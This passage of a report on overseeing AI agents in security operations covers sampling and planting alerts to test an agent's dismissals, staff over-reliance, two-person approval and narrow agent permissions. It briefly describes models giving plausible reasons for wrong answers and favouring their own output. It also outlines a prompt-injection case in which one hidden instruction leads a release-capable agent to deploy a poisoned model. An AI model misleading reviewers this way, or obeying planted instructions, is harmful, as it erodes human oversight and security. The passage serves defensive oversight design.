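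| Sorting alerts | Ranks them and proposes which to dismiss | Dismissed alerts, including some that the team planted |
| Reporting an incident | Drafts the text | Every fact that goes to a customer or regulator |

Dismissed alerts are the hardest to check. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." If an agent dismisses 1,000 alerts a week and 5 are real attacks, an analyst who rereads 50 at random has only about a 23 per cent chance of seeing any of the five. The team can learn more by planting alerts from known attacks. If the agent catches 60 out of 60, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the agent misses less than about 5 per cent of attacks of that kind, though the team learns little about how it handles new ones.

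People also stop checking the model's output. Over-reliance got the highest risk rating in almost all of the interviews, and a few participants admitted that they did not always verify what they got from a model. One manager described how staff skip a review because the last few were fine, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions that nobody agreed to let it make. Asking the model for an explanation may not help, because it can produce plausible reasons for a wrong answer. Planted errors are a better safeguard here too, since they show whether reviewers are still reading.

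Several staff at the centres relied on a rule that two people must approve important changes. An agent should not count as one of the two. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to doubt a model's approval of a patch that it or a copy of it wrote. A second model from another company may catch some errors, but it cannot be held accountable for the result. In ISC2's 2026 survey, only half of respondents said a human decision-maker is held accountable when an AI recommendation leads to a wrong outcome. The accountable person in the RACI matrix should therefore stay the same when an agent takes over the work.

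An agent also needs narrower permissions than the employee it helps, because of prompt injection. An agent that reviews retrained models needs only read access to the registry and the test results. If it could also release models, one hidden instruction could put a poisoned version into service.

In the invented workload above, agents would save less time than the automated checks did. With weekly retraining and one version in ten flagged, the team does about 62 full reviews a year. Suppose an agent drafts each review, checking a draft takes two hours, and one draft in three is so wrong that the reviewer has to start again. The average review then takes 2 + 6/3 = 4 hours instead of 6, which saves about 125 hours a year, or a tenth of one person's time. This estimate assumes the reviewer notices every bad draft.

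Noticing a model's errors takes experience, and some of the people interviewed thought that only experts could do it reliably. Yet 56 per cent of respondents to ISC2's 2026 survey said that AI had reduced the need for entry-level security staff in the past year, while 12 per cent said it had increased demand. A company that lets agents do all the junior work saves money now, but in five years it will have fewer people who can check the agents. It could have each new analyst investigate some alerts by hand every week and compare the results with the agent's, which would both train the analyst and test the agent.
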